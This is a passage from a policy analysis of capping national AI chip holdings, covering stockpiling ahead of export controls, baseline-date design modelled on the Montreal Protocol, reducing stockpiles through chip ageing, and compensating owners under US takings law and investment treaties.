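In a response quoted by The Sun Malaysia, Nvidia said that internet and cloud companies often order many months in advance. World sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, so four of China's largest technology companies would probably have placed big orders anyway. Ordering early also didn't guarantee delivery. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) reported that the October 2023 rules put more than $5 billion of Chinese orders at risk.

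The evidence of deliberate stockpiling is better for the H20 in early 2025. Nikkei Asia reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a possible ban since 2024. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. That is about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The rush orders exceeded $12 billion, and several billion dollars' worth arrived before the US government imposed a licence requirement in April.

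The Standard cites a higher figure of at least $16 billion in H20 orders from Chinese companies between January and March. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares this with Nvidia's average Chinese revenue of $4.27 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. But this compares orders with completed sales. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to April 2025 show $4.6 billion of H20 sales, and Fortune (2025) reports that the ban cost it another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. Without the ban, Nvidia would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s, 66% above the previous year's quarterly average. World sales of computing power were growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or nearly 80% over the same interval.

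The rush to buy Nvidia's H20 chips ahead of a limit is clear in the orders but barely visible in the deliveries, perhaps because Nvidia could not make the chips fast enough. Demand was also rising because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a popular, inexpensive model in January, which Tencent began adding to its WeChat app in February. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that every major technology company had been stockpiling H20s, but also cited the chips' strong performance as a reason to buy them.

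### Memory and chipmaking machines

Buyers moved much faster when a supplier had goods to sell. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on advanced high-bandwidth memory and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 7 million memory stacks to China in those four weeks. It puts China's total stockpile at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The four-week figure may be too high, since the paper also describes the rush as lasting the whole quarter.

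The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each. Huawei had also obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each, so the two stockpiles nearly matched. The 7 million stacks alone were enough for 875,000 processors, with the computing power of around 700,000 H100s, or about that of the whole Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle.

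Huawei's memory stock is the strongest case of stockpiling. TrendForce cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, according to which Huawei judged that it had enough memory for a year's production. A company with secure supplies would have little reason to store that much. Samsung would probably have made some of the sales anyway, because it had failed to win enough business from Western makers of AI chips. Patel and colleagues also blame the American government for letting news of the controls circulate for months.

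The evidence on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, is more ambiguous. The Netherlands announced export controls in June 2023, but ASML could ship certain machines to China under existing licences until the end of the year. Shen (2023) reported that Chinese imports of Dutch machines rose by 64.8% in the first seven months of 2023, to $2.58 billion. ASML had forecast about $2.36 billion for the entire year.

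Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* gives the most dramatic figure. China imported 16 Dutch machines worth $762.7 million in November 2023, 1,050% more by value than in November 2022. But the November 2022 imports must have been worth only about $66 million, less than the price of two such machines. The analyst Jan-Peter Kleinhans, quoted in TechNode (2023), noted that ASML's lead time was about 18 months. Machines that arrived in late 2023 would therefore have been ordered in the spring or summer of 2022, before the first US chip controls that October. Buyers may have pressed for faster delivery, but they could not have ordered these machines in response to the Dutch announcement.

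Sales did not drop soon after the deadline passed, as they should have if buyers had only brought purchases forward. China still provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). ASML expected about 20% in 2026, though a lower share could also mean that customers elsewhere were buying more. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five leading equipment makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That growth, about 29% a year, could reflect ordinary factory building as well as fear of new rules.

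The Chinese memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on an export blacklist, according to Patel and colleagues. CXMT was still not on the list in September 2025. Other buyers stockpiled during the delay between American controls and matching ones in Japan and the Netherlands, which often lasted six months or more.

### Before the US rule of November 2026

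There were signs of another rush just before the November 2026 rule on remote access, but nobody has published quantities. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Three days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres and that grey-market traders had begun to stockpile restricted ones. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made them expect tighter rules.

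Chinese buyers had a lot to lose from tighter controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that ending H200 licences and robust enforcement against remote access and smuggling would together double the American lead over China in computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve.

Spending was already rising quickly before the scandal. Alibaba's capital expenditure grew by 60% in the year to the July–September quarter, to $7.6 billion (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*), so a similar increase in the next quarter would not be evidence of a rush to buy. But some of the earlier spending may have been a response to a bill to regulate remote access, which the House of Representatives had passed in January.

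The rule left little time to buy. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed it on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, with a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already on their way. Large existing rentals also needed a licence by February 2027, so a company that rushed to sign a long contract on 12 November could not count on keeping the chips, which lowered p in the formula.

### Losing supply and facing a ceiling

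These buyers all expected to lose access to a product, whereas an owner facing a cap would expect a limit on its total holdings. The US government didn't take back chips, memory or machines that reached China legally before a deadline, so p was close to 100% for anything that arrived in time. V was also high, because the alternative might have been no comparable chips at all. Under a cap, owners could still replace old chips with new ones, and buying early would be worthwhile only if it raised their total holdings.

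The cases are more informative about speed. They show that buyers can move a very large stock with a month's notice, and that suppliers will help. But Chinese companies were a small part of the market and could outbid others. If every large owner tried to buy early, together they could not get more chips than the factories made, so a worldwide rush would at first mostly raise prices and shift chips to the richest buyers. Owners might also keep old machines they would otherwise scrap. A long negotiation would be worse, because manufacturers would have time to expand.

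### Comparing the remedies

Suppose two companies each hold 500,000 H100-equivalents when year-long talks on a cap begin. One increases its stock 2.6-fold, matching the world's recent annual growth, and reaches 1.3 million. The other rushes to buy before the cap and reaches 2 million. Both buy at a steady pace.

| Rule | Steady company may hold | Rushing company may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings when the talks end | 1.3 million | 2 million |
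| Holdings when the talks began | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Holdings when the talks began, times 2.6 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Freeze after six months of talks | 900,000 | 1.25 million |
| Same ceiling for every company | 1 million | 1 million |
| Deliveries limited to 400,000 during the talks | 900,000 | 900,000 |

A baseline date in the past removes the reward for rushing to buy, but it would also make the steady company give up about three-fifths of its chips. Multiplying every owner's past holdings by the same factor solves this. The date then determines each owner's share, and negotiators can set the overall level separately. They would need reliable records of past holdings, and owners would have to believe that the date won't change.

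An interim freeze stops both companies from growing while diplomats negotiate the rest of the agreement. A company that rushes to buy chips before the freeze keeps what it gained, so the freeze needs to start almost as soon as the talks do. A freeze would also preserve the American lead over China while the talks lasted, which would give Washington less reason to finish them.

A single ceiling for everybody gives no credit for earlier purchases. But negotiators may set that ceiling with existing stocks in mind, as they did for missile launchers in SALT I. A government that expects this can still improve its position by building up its stock before the talks.

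Limits on deliveries stop a buying rush directly, but they leave unsold goods with the manufacturer. After the H20 ban, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, even though it reused about $1 billion of materials. A holdings cap would have to count this unsold inventory too, or a manufacturer could keep chips ready for its customers until the agreement failed.

**Penalties for late purchases** could leave owners some flexibility. In the example with the generous date, the company expected to gain $19,000 on each extra chip and had a 90% chance of keeping it. A fee of more than about $21,000 on each late chip it kept would make buying ahead of the limit unprofitable. The authority would probably set the fee too low to deter some owners, because it does not know how much each expects to earn from a chip.

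Calculating shares as of a past date, combined with an early limit on deliveries, looks like the best protection against buying ahead. A single government can surprise buyers with a rule that takes effect in three days, but countries negotiating a treaty usually can't, so they need a date from before buyers learned that a limit was coming.

### The Montreal Protocol's base year

Countries faced a similar problem when they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and chose 1986 as the base year. Each industrialised member had to freeze its consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Members later replaced this schedule with a faster one that ended in a phase-out.

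Suppose a country consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986 and 130,000 in 1988. The table compares its allowance under the original schedule with what it would have received under a later base year.

| Period | 1986 base year | 1988 base year |
|---|---|---|
| From July 1989 | 100,000 tonnes | 130,000 tonnes |
| From July 1993 | 80,000 tonnes | 104,000 tonnes |
| From July 1998 | 50,000 tonnes | 65,000 tonnes |

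The 1986 base year was already over when the countries signed, so nothing they bought or produced afterwards could raise their allowances. If the base year had been 1988, every extra tonne that year would have increased a country's allowance for a decade.

A narrow exception covered factories already under way. A country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 figure if it had begun or contracted for the plant before the signing and provided for it in national legislation before 1987. The plant had to be complete by the end of 1990, and national consumption could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person. A chip agreement could treat half-built data centres the same way, with a cut-off date for contracts and a cap on how much they add.

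The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low CFC consumption an extra ten years to comply and set their baseline at their average consumption in 1995–97. Those years were still in the future, so a country could increase its allowance by using more CFCs. The protocol limited this incentive by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. China might ask for a later baseline for chips on similar grounds, and a fixed maximum would limit how much it could gain by rushing to buy chips.

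The Montreal Protocol limited the yearly flow of CFCs, whereas a holdings cap limits the stock an owner has. The Protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a company could store CFCs before the freeze and use them later without exceeding anyone's allowance. The United States discouraged this stockpiling with a tax from January 1990. The tax covered new CFCs, at $1.37 a pound for the most common types, and stocks that businesses held for sale or manufacturing on the day it began. A similar tax on chips could apply to those an owner had added since the baseline date.

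The protocol would be hard to copy mainly because the world's stock of AI computing power grows so fast. Two and a half years passed between the end of the protocol's base year and the freeze. At 2.6 times a year, the stock would grow about elevenfold in that time, so a cap at the base-year level would remove roughly nine-tenths of it. A chip agreement could borrow the protocol's early date but would need its own way to set the cap.

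### Joining, building up and leaving

A country could also build up its supply by joining the agreement, buying chips and equipment that members refuse to sell to outsiders, and then withdrawing. The treaty notes of If Anyone Builds It identify equipment as a greater concern than chips, because chips have a fairly short working life while a factory can keep making new ones for years. The draft treaty therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment.

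A member that imports a million H100-equivalents and then leaves may struggle to get more. If it instead imports the equipment to make 500,000 a year, it has fewer chips at first but 1.5 million after three years, and other countries cannot stop production by refusing to sell it chips. It would still need spare parts, materials and memory, so export controls could slow it down. CXMT's purchases in 2024 suggest that a determined buyer would stockpile equipment as well.

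Members could require a long notice period for withdrawal. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country generally had to wait four years before it could give notice, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. Members also had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, so leaving meant losing trade. The MIRI draft's ban on selling chips to outsiders gives a country a similarly strong reason to join, but much less reason to stay once it can make its own chips.

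A stricter option, also mentioned in the treaty notes, is to ban all production of new AI chips. This would prevent a member from building up its supply while the agreement is in force, but it would also mean losing every service the new chips could have provided. A less drastic version would count chipmaking equipment against each country's cap, for example by adding a year of the equipment's potential output to the country's holdings. The factory in the example would then use up 500,000 H100-equivalents of the country's cap before it made any chips.

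## Chip ageing as a gradual reduction

An authority could reduce holdings above the cap without destroying working chips by banning their owners from replacing chips that break or are scrapped. The speed of this reduction is hard to estimate, partly because people use "chip lifetime" to mean three different things.

A chip fails physically when it stops working and nobody can repair it, which removes it from the stock. It loses economic value as the income it earns falls towards the cost of running it, but it leaves the stock only if its owner decides to scrap it. It loses relative performance when faster chips come out, but its own speed stays the same and it remains in the stock. A cluster of H100s would finish a given training run just as quickly in 2031 as in 2026, and better algorithms would make the resulting model more capable.

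### Interruptions and permanent failures

The best-known failure data come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which 16,384 GPUs worked on one job. The job stopped 466 times, and 47 of those stops were planned. Meta attributed 148 of the other 419 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Together these 220 faults come to about nine per hundred chips a year. People often repeat this as a 9% failure rate, which is a mistake, as Zeoli (2026) explains in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*

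Meta counted each time a job stopped, which can happen without a chip failing permanently. The GPUs in such a job work in step, so a single fault can stop all of them. The operator then restarts from the last saved copy of the model, and a reset is often enough to get the faulty chip working again. Recent Nvidia chips also have spare rows of memory and can switch to one when a row goes bad. Meta's staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days.

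One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors stopped it 37 times, and engineers traced all the stops to seven servers. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, about 30% of them from GPU memory or faulty GPU computation. With eight chips to a server, that is roughly three such faults per hundred chips a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. But Meta's data for 100,000 GPUs show a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the smaller job's overall rate per chip. The difference probably comes more from the job's size and set-up than from wear.

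Records of replaced chips are better evidence but scarce. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its A100s had 14,821 critical errors and its H100s had 1,821, but the operators replaced only six chips.

| Cluster | Chips and period | What the count covers | Per hundred chips a year |
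|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 over 54 days | 220 interruptions from GPU and memory faults | 9 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 205 interruptions from GPU and memory faults | About 3 |
| Delta, A100s | 448 over 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.36 |
| Delta, H100s | 608 over 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.82 |

Only two H100s were replaced, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's H100s were new and busy only 41% of the time, so chips in a large training cluster may well wear out faster. The two replaced chips failed because of memory errors that the spare rows could not fix, and such failures could become more common as the spares run out.

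Whole servers break down much more often than chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware in the company's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. Without repairs, even the lower rate would remove about 22% of the hardware in a year. How well a replacement ban worked would therefore depend heavily on what owners could repair.

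### Why owners retire chips

Operators report that chips can work for many years. According to Zeoli, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both clouds dropped the K80 after about seven. All of these chips still worked when they were retired. A Google executive said in October 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used.

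These accounts leave out how many of the original chips had failed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's experience is more informative. The lab ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct. But the 0.4% figure covers only this kind of fault.

Companies' accounts assume shorter useful lives. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the figures from their latest annual reports, none of which separates GPUs from other servers.

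| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Amazon | Six years, five for some equipment | Some cut from six to five in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |

(PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) should not be read as news of longer server lives, since a data centre's life is separate from that of its chips.)

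Cooper (2026) notes in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that server lives were commonly three or four years before companies began to extend them. Some investors accuse the companies of overstating useful lives to raise their reported profits. Cooper is not persuaded, because a useful life is the time a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. Amazon shortened its useful life for servers, citing the pace of AI development, and took about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early. A company that could not buy new equipment would be unlikely to retire what it had early.

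Rental prices fall long before chips fail. Renting an A100 cost $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud in 2020 and between $1.02 and $1.58 on the market six years later, which Zeoli calculates as a decline of about 18% a year. Power and space for the chip cost about $0.40 an hour. If rents kept falling at that rate, they would no longer cover those costs after another five to seven years, and owners would have no reason to run an A100, which would then be 11 to 13 years old.

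Chip rents fall largely because owners add faster chips, so under a replacement ban the decline would probably slow or even reverse. When capacity ran short in the winter of 2025–26, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October to $2.35 in March. The following August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029. Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts move prices, so a few months of data can mislead. Still, a ban would create a lasting shortage, which would weaken owners' main reason for scrapping old chips.

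### How fast the stock would shrink

If a stock loses the same share every year, its size is:

remaining stock = starting stock × (1 − annual loss rate)^years

For example, a stockpile of 1.5 million H100-equivalents that shrinks by 9% a year falls to 936,000 after five years (1.5 million × 0.91^5). The next table gives the share left at three rates of decline, with and without repairs.

| Annual loss before repairs | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | After 5 years, two-thirds repaired | After 10 years, two-thirds repaired |
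|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 86% | 74% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 71% | 50% |

The 3% rate is at the top of the plausible range for Delta's H100s. The 9% rate comes from the misreading of the Llama 3 data, and the 20% rate is close to IBM's lower figure with no repairs. A rate of 3% or less seems the most realistic for chips that nobody can repair.

The two-thirds repair rate is an assumption, and an owner that salvages parts could do better. Suppose a fifth of a company's eight-chip servers fail each year, each because of a single dead chip. Technicians could take the 56 good chips from eight failed servers and use them to fill seven servers. The company would then lose 2.5% of its chips a year instead of 20%, and would still have 78% of them after ten years.

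The authority could forbid repairs and stop manufacturers from selling spare parts. But inspectors would have to watch every workshop, and owners would lose working chips at random, whenever a fan or power supply broke.

Operators also hold spares. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 servers with four more kept as spares, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs may need 5% extra capacity. Spares keep the working fleet at full size for longer, but they count towards an owner's holdings, so they do not slow the decline in the total. At the replacement rate of Delta's H100s, a 5% reserve would cover about six years of failures.

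### Comparison with destruction deadlines

The table compares the CFE Treaty's 40-month schedule with chip ageing alone for the company that has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and a cap of one million.

| Chips gone after | 16 months | 28 months | 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE schedule | 125,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.8% loss a year | 16,000 | 28,000 | 40,000 |
| 3% loss a year | 60,000 | 103,000 | 145,000 |
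| 9% loss a year | 177,000 | 296,000 | 405,000 |
| 20% loss a year | 386,000 | 609,000 | 787,000 |

Ageing would shrink the company's stockpile as fast as the treaty requires only if loss rates were well above those recorded for chips. At 3% a year, the company would take more than 13 years to reach the cap. At 0.8%, roughly the rate for Delta's H100s, it would take about 50 years.

Real losses would not be constant, because chips may fail more often as they age and owners may retire whole generations at once. If every owner scrapped its chips at exactly six years old, the stock would shrink very slowly at first because most of the chips would be new. After past growth of 2.6 times a year, only 6% of the stock would be gone three years into the ban and 38% after five. The other 62% would go in the sixth year. A government that wanted an early reduction would get very little from such a rule,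 and owners would have years to lobby for its repeal.

### How owners could slow the decline

Chips that are switched off wear very little. If running chips fail at 9% a year and the company with 1.5 million puts half of them in storage, it would have about 1.22 million working chips after five years, compared with 936,000 if it had run them all. It would give up the income from the stored chips, but a government that wanted a reserve might be willing to pay for that.

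An owner can also protect its best chips, for example by giving the heaviest work to its A100s, running its B200s cooler and more slowly, and using spare parts on the B200s first. If a company had equal numbers of the two and lost every A100, it would have half as many chips but only 12% less computing speed. The authority should therefore measure the decline in H100-equivalents.

If stockpiles were reduced by letting chips age, inspectors would still have to verify that chips had been destroyed, because an owner could report working chips as failed. They would have to do this in small batches for many years.

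### Replacement at equal performance

A complete ban would gradually leave hospitals, banks and other users with unreliable machines, so governments would probably allow some replacements. The rule for counting replacements matters a great deal. If a company with only H100s lost 9% of them a year and replaced each with a B200, it would have the same number of chips after five years but 48% more computing speed.

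A better rule would let an owner buy one H100-equivalent of new chips for each one it retires. The owner could then replace unreliable hardware while its total stayed level. The new chips would probably still be better in ways that H100-equivalents don't measure, so the owner's real capacity would slowly rise.

The exchange should be open to any old chip, working or broken. If only broken chips qualified, inspectors would have to judge whether each one could be repaired, and owners might break chips on purpose. If any chip qualifies, inspectors need only confirm that the old chip is destroyed before the new one arrives, so that the owner can't collect a replacement and then repair the original.

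Equal replacement suits an owner that is already at its cap. If an owner is above its cap, the authority could allow it less than one new unit for each old one. The table shows how long the company with 1.5 million would take to reach one million if it traded in 20% of its stock each year.

| New units allowed for each old unit | Net loss a year | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | Never |
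| Two-thirds | 6.7% | 5.9 years |
| Half | 10% | 3.8 years |
| None | 20% | 1.8 years |

The last row is the least realistic, because an owner that gets nothing in return has no reason to hand in a working chip. Under the two-thirds rule, the owner might gain from the exchange. Suppose each new unit could support 77% more agent work than an old one, the same as the world's average gain in the year to mid-2026. Exchanging three old units for two new ones would then give the owner about 18% more agent capacity, while its holdings fell by a third. If it received only half a new unit for each old one, it would have about 11% less capacity.

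Owners will therefore tend to trade in chips quickly only when the exchange increases their useful capacity, which the cap is partly meant to prevent. A stricter ratio would need a deadline, after which the owner must destroy any chips it still holds above the cap.

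## Paying owners for chips taken out of use

A government that orders companies to destroy hardware they bought lawfully can expect them to ask for compensation. The amount depends heavily on whether the government pays the price of a new chip, the price of a used one, or the income the owner would have earned from the chip.

### Three values for a million chips

At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $31,250 per H100, one million H100-equivalents would have cost about $31 billion.

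New H100s had become slightly cheaper by August 2026. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) cites guides that price them at $25,000 to $31,000. A complete eight-chip server cost $250,000 to $320,000, or up to $40,000 per chip. This is more than the price of a chip alone because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory and links.

Used H100s sold for about $15,000 to $20,000 that month, according to Morph's *NVIDIA H100 Price and Specs (November 2026)* (2026). This figure is uncertain. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its own prices do not come from independently observed sales. The market is also volatile. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, reports that used H100s cost as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage and then fell sharply in price, while new ones stayed between $25,000 and $40,000. The used market is also small relative to a purchase of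 a million chips. A marketplace for used H100s and A100s that opened in July 2026 had received requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

Lost income is the hardest value to estimate because even the current rent is uncertain. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised ones. By 25 November, the median advertised rent in Morph's survey was $4.00.

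Suppose an H100 has five working years left and customers rent it 80% of the time. Power, space and upkeep cost $0.70 an hour, rents fall by 18% a year (as the A100's did), and the owner discounts future income at 10% a year. At a starting rent of $2.74 an hour, the chip earns $19,200 in the first year and costs $6,100 to run, which leaves $13,100. In the fifth year, it earns only about $2,500 after running costs. The net income over all five years is worth about $29,500 today.

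| Basis of payment | Per H100 | One million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New price, 2025 | $31,250 | $31 billion |
| New price, August 2026 | $25,000–31,000 | $25–31 billion |
| Resale price, August 2026 | $15,000–20,000 | $15–20 billion |
| Lost income, $2.74 an hour falling 18% a year | $29,500 | $30 billion |
| Lost income, $2.74 an hour falling 35% a year | $18,600 | $19 billion |
| Lost income, $4.00 an hour falling 18% a year | $53,800 | $54 billion |

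The price of a new chip is too generous for one that is three years old. The resale price is lower partly because the buyer has to supply a server, a building and customers, and takes the risk that rents will fall. Lost income includes everything the service earns, including the return on the server and the building, so a government that paid for lost income and then separately for the building would pay for some of it twice.

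Recent rents are a poor guide to the next five years. The H100 rent index in Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) rose by almost 60% in a year, to $3.11, but the article cites a view that more cautious lenders had pushed would-be buyers into renting. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that supply may increase. Claims could also differ between owners of identical chips. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output fell, so a company that rents out its chips could claim more than one that uses them to sell AI services.

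Newer chips give similar values per H100-equivalent. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports a B200 rent of $8.92 an hour in one index, which is $3.92 per H100-equivalent, and says that about nine months of rent covers the chip's cost. That implies a cost of roughly $26,000 per H100-equivalent if the chip is always rented. But a newer chip can earn rent for more years, so its owner would lose more income.

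Prices in China are far higher than in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers on offer for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000. Chinese owners would see a payment at American prices as confiscation, but a payment at black-market prices would reward smuggling. It would be simpler for each government to pay the owners in its own country.

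### Buildings, power and loans

A million H100s need about 1,000 megawatts. At an assumed $12 million per megawatt, their buildings and cooling cost $12 billion. The owner could sell or reuse some of these, and would lose $6 billion if they fell to half their value. Power contracts would add a smaller loss, about $130 million a year if the owner had agreed to buy the electricity at $60 a megawatt-hour and could resell it at $45.

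Loans don't add to the value of the chips, but they determine who receives the compensation and who goes bankrupt. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that lenders typically advance 70–80% of the hardware's value. Lenders want the project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments, and usually require a five-year contract under which a financially strong customer pays whether or not it uses the chips.

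Suppose an owner bought an H100 for $31,250, borrowing 75% of the price and repaying the loan in equal parts over five years. After a year, the owner still owes $18,750. If the government then pays the chip's resale value of $17,500, the lender takes all of it and the owner still owes $1,250. Payment at resale value could bankrupt owners that bought recently with borrowed money, even if a court considered the price fair.

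Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* argues that interest rates on chip-backed loans depend mostly on the credit of the customer renting the chips and the length of its contract. CoreWeave, for example, paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a Meta contract and about 10% on unsecured bonds, according to Nishball and colleagues. If an order to destroy the chips also released Meta from its contract, the lender would lose most of its security.

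A customer could end up paying for chips that no longer exist if the order did not release it from its payments. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them. The five-year agreement is a "hell-or-high-water" lease, which normally obliges the user to pay whatever happens to the equipment. A compensation law would have to specify how the owner, the lender and the user share the money.

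Destroying chips could also deprive lenders of their fallback if a borrower defaults. For example, the lenders behind a $5 billion facility for xAI may take over its 200,000-GPU cluster and rent it out if the company defaults, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). Nvidia has promised its cloud customers up to $118 billion in guarantees, according to 中财网, but under these it would buy computing capacity that nobody else rents, so they might not cover chips that can no longer compute.

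Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors already value chips used as collateral at less than Nvidia thinks they are worth. If debt for AI hardware and data centres exceeds $7 trillion by 2029, as Nishball and colleagues forecast, a cap introduced then could threaten many more lenders than one introduced now.

### The US Fifth Amendment

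The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation." Owners would have their strongest claim to payment if the government ordered them to hand over their chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop it made them give up. The ruling confirmed that the duty to pay covers movable goods as well as land.

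The law is less clear if owners must destroy their own chips. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to apple orchards. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the cedars it sacrificed to save the more valuable apple trees. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), an appeals court denied compensation to owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, after a federal rule required them to destroy or surrender the devices. The court reasoned that federal law had already banned machine guns when the owners bought their bump stocks. (The Supreme Court later struck down the bump-stock rule for other reasons.) Chip owners could reply that no law limited their holdings when they bought their chips.

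Courts would probably judge a ban on using the chips by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which considers how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable investment expectations, and what kind of government action it is. The result depends largely on whether a court measures the loss against each chip or the whole fleet. A company that must switch off 500,000 of its 1.5 million chips loses all use of those chips but only a third of its fleet, and a one-third loss is usually too small for an owner to win compensation.

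Owners would argue that a few companies should not have to pay for a benefit to everyone. The government would answer that it could never afford safety rules if it had to pay for every loss they cause. It might add that the cap makes the remaining chips scarcer and so more valuable. A company that destroyed 500,000 chips worth $17,500 each would lose nothing overall if its other million chips rose in value by half. But the majority in *Horne* refused to deduct the benefit of higher raisin prices from what the government owed, and a court might treat chips the same way.

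When US courts order payment, they normally award market value rather than lost profits, and they exclude any price rise caused by the government's own project. This suggests using the resale figure of $15–20 billion. The Constitution seems likely to require payment for a forced handover. Courts could rule either way on destruction, and a government that wanted the chips destroyed quickly would do better to offer payment by statute than to wait years for a ruling.

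### Investment treaties

Investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against a government before an international tribunal. Most of these treaties forbid expropriation without compensation, but tribunals disagree about how far that ban applies to rules that protect the public.

In 2005, the Canadian company Methanex lost its claim over California's ban on a petrol additive. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is normally not expropriation unless the government had promised the investor not to regulate. In 2016, Philip Morris also lost its case over Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules. But in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), the tribunal awarded $16 million for land the government had taken for a nature reserve, and held that the environmental purpose did not affect the duty to pay. An order to destroy chips looks more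 like Costa Rica's taking of land, while a limit on their use looks more like Uruguay's packaging rules.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how the two kinds of law can combine. In 2016 its Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but required compensation for some lost generating rights and for certain investments. Companies had made these investments in the few months between a government decision to extend the plants' lives and its reversal after the Fukushima accident. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, and the Swedish company Vattenfall dropped its treaty claim. Chip owners could make a similar argument if a government urged them to build data centres shortly before imposing a cap.

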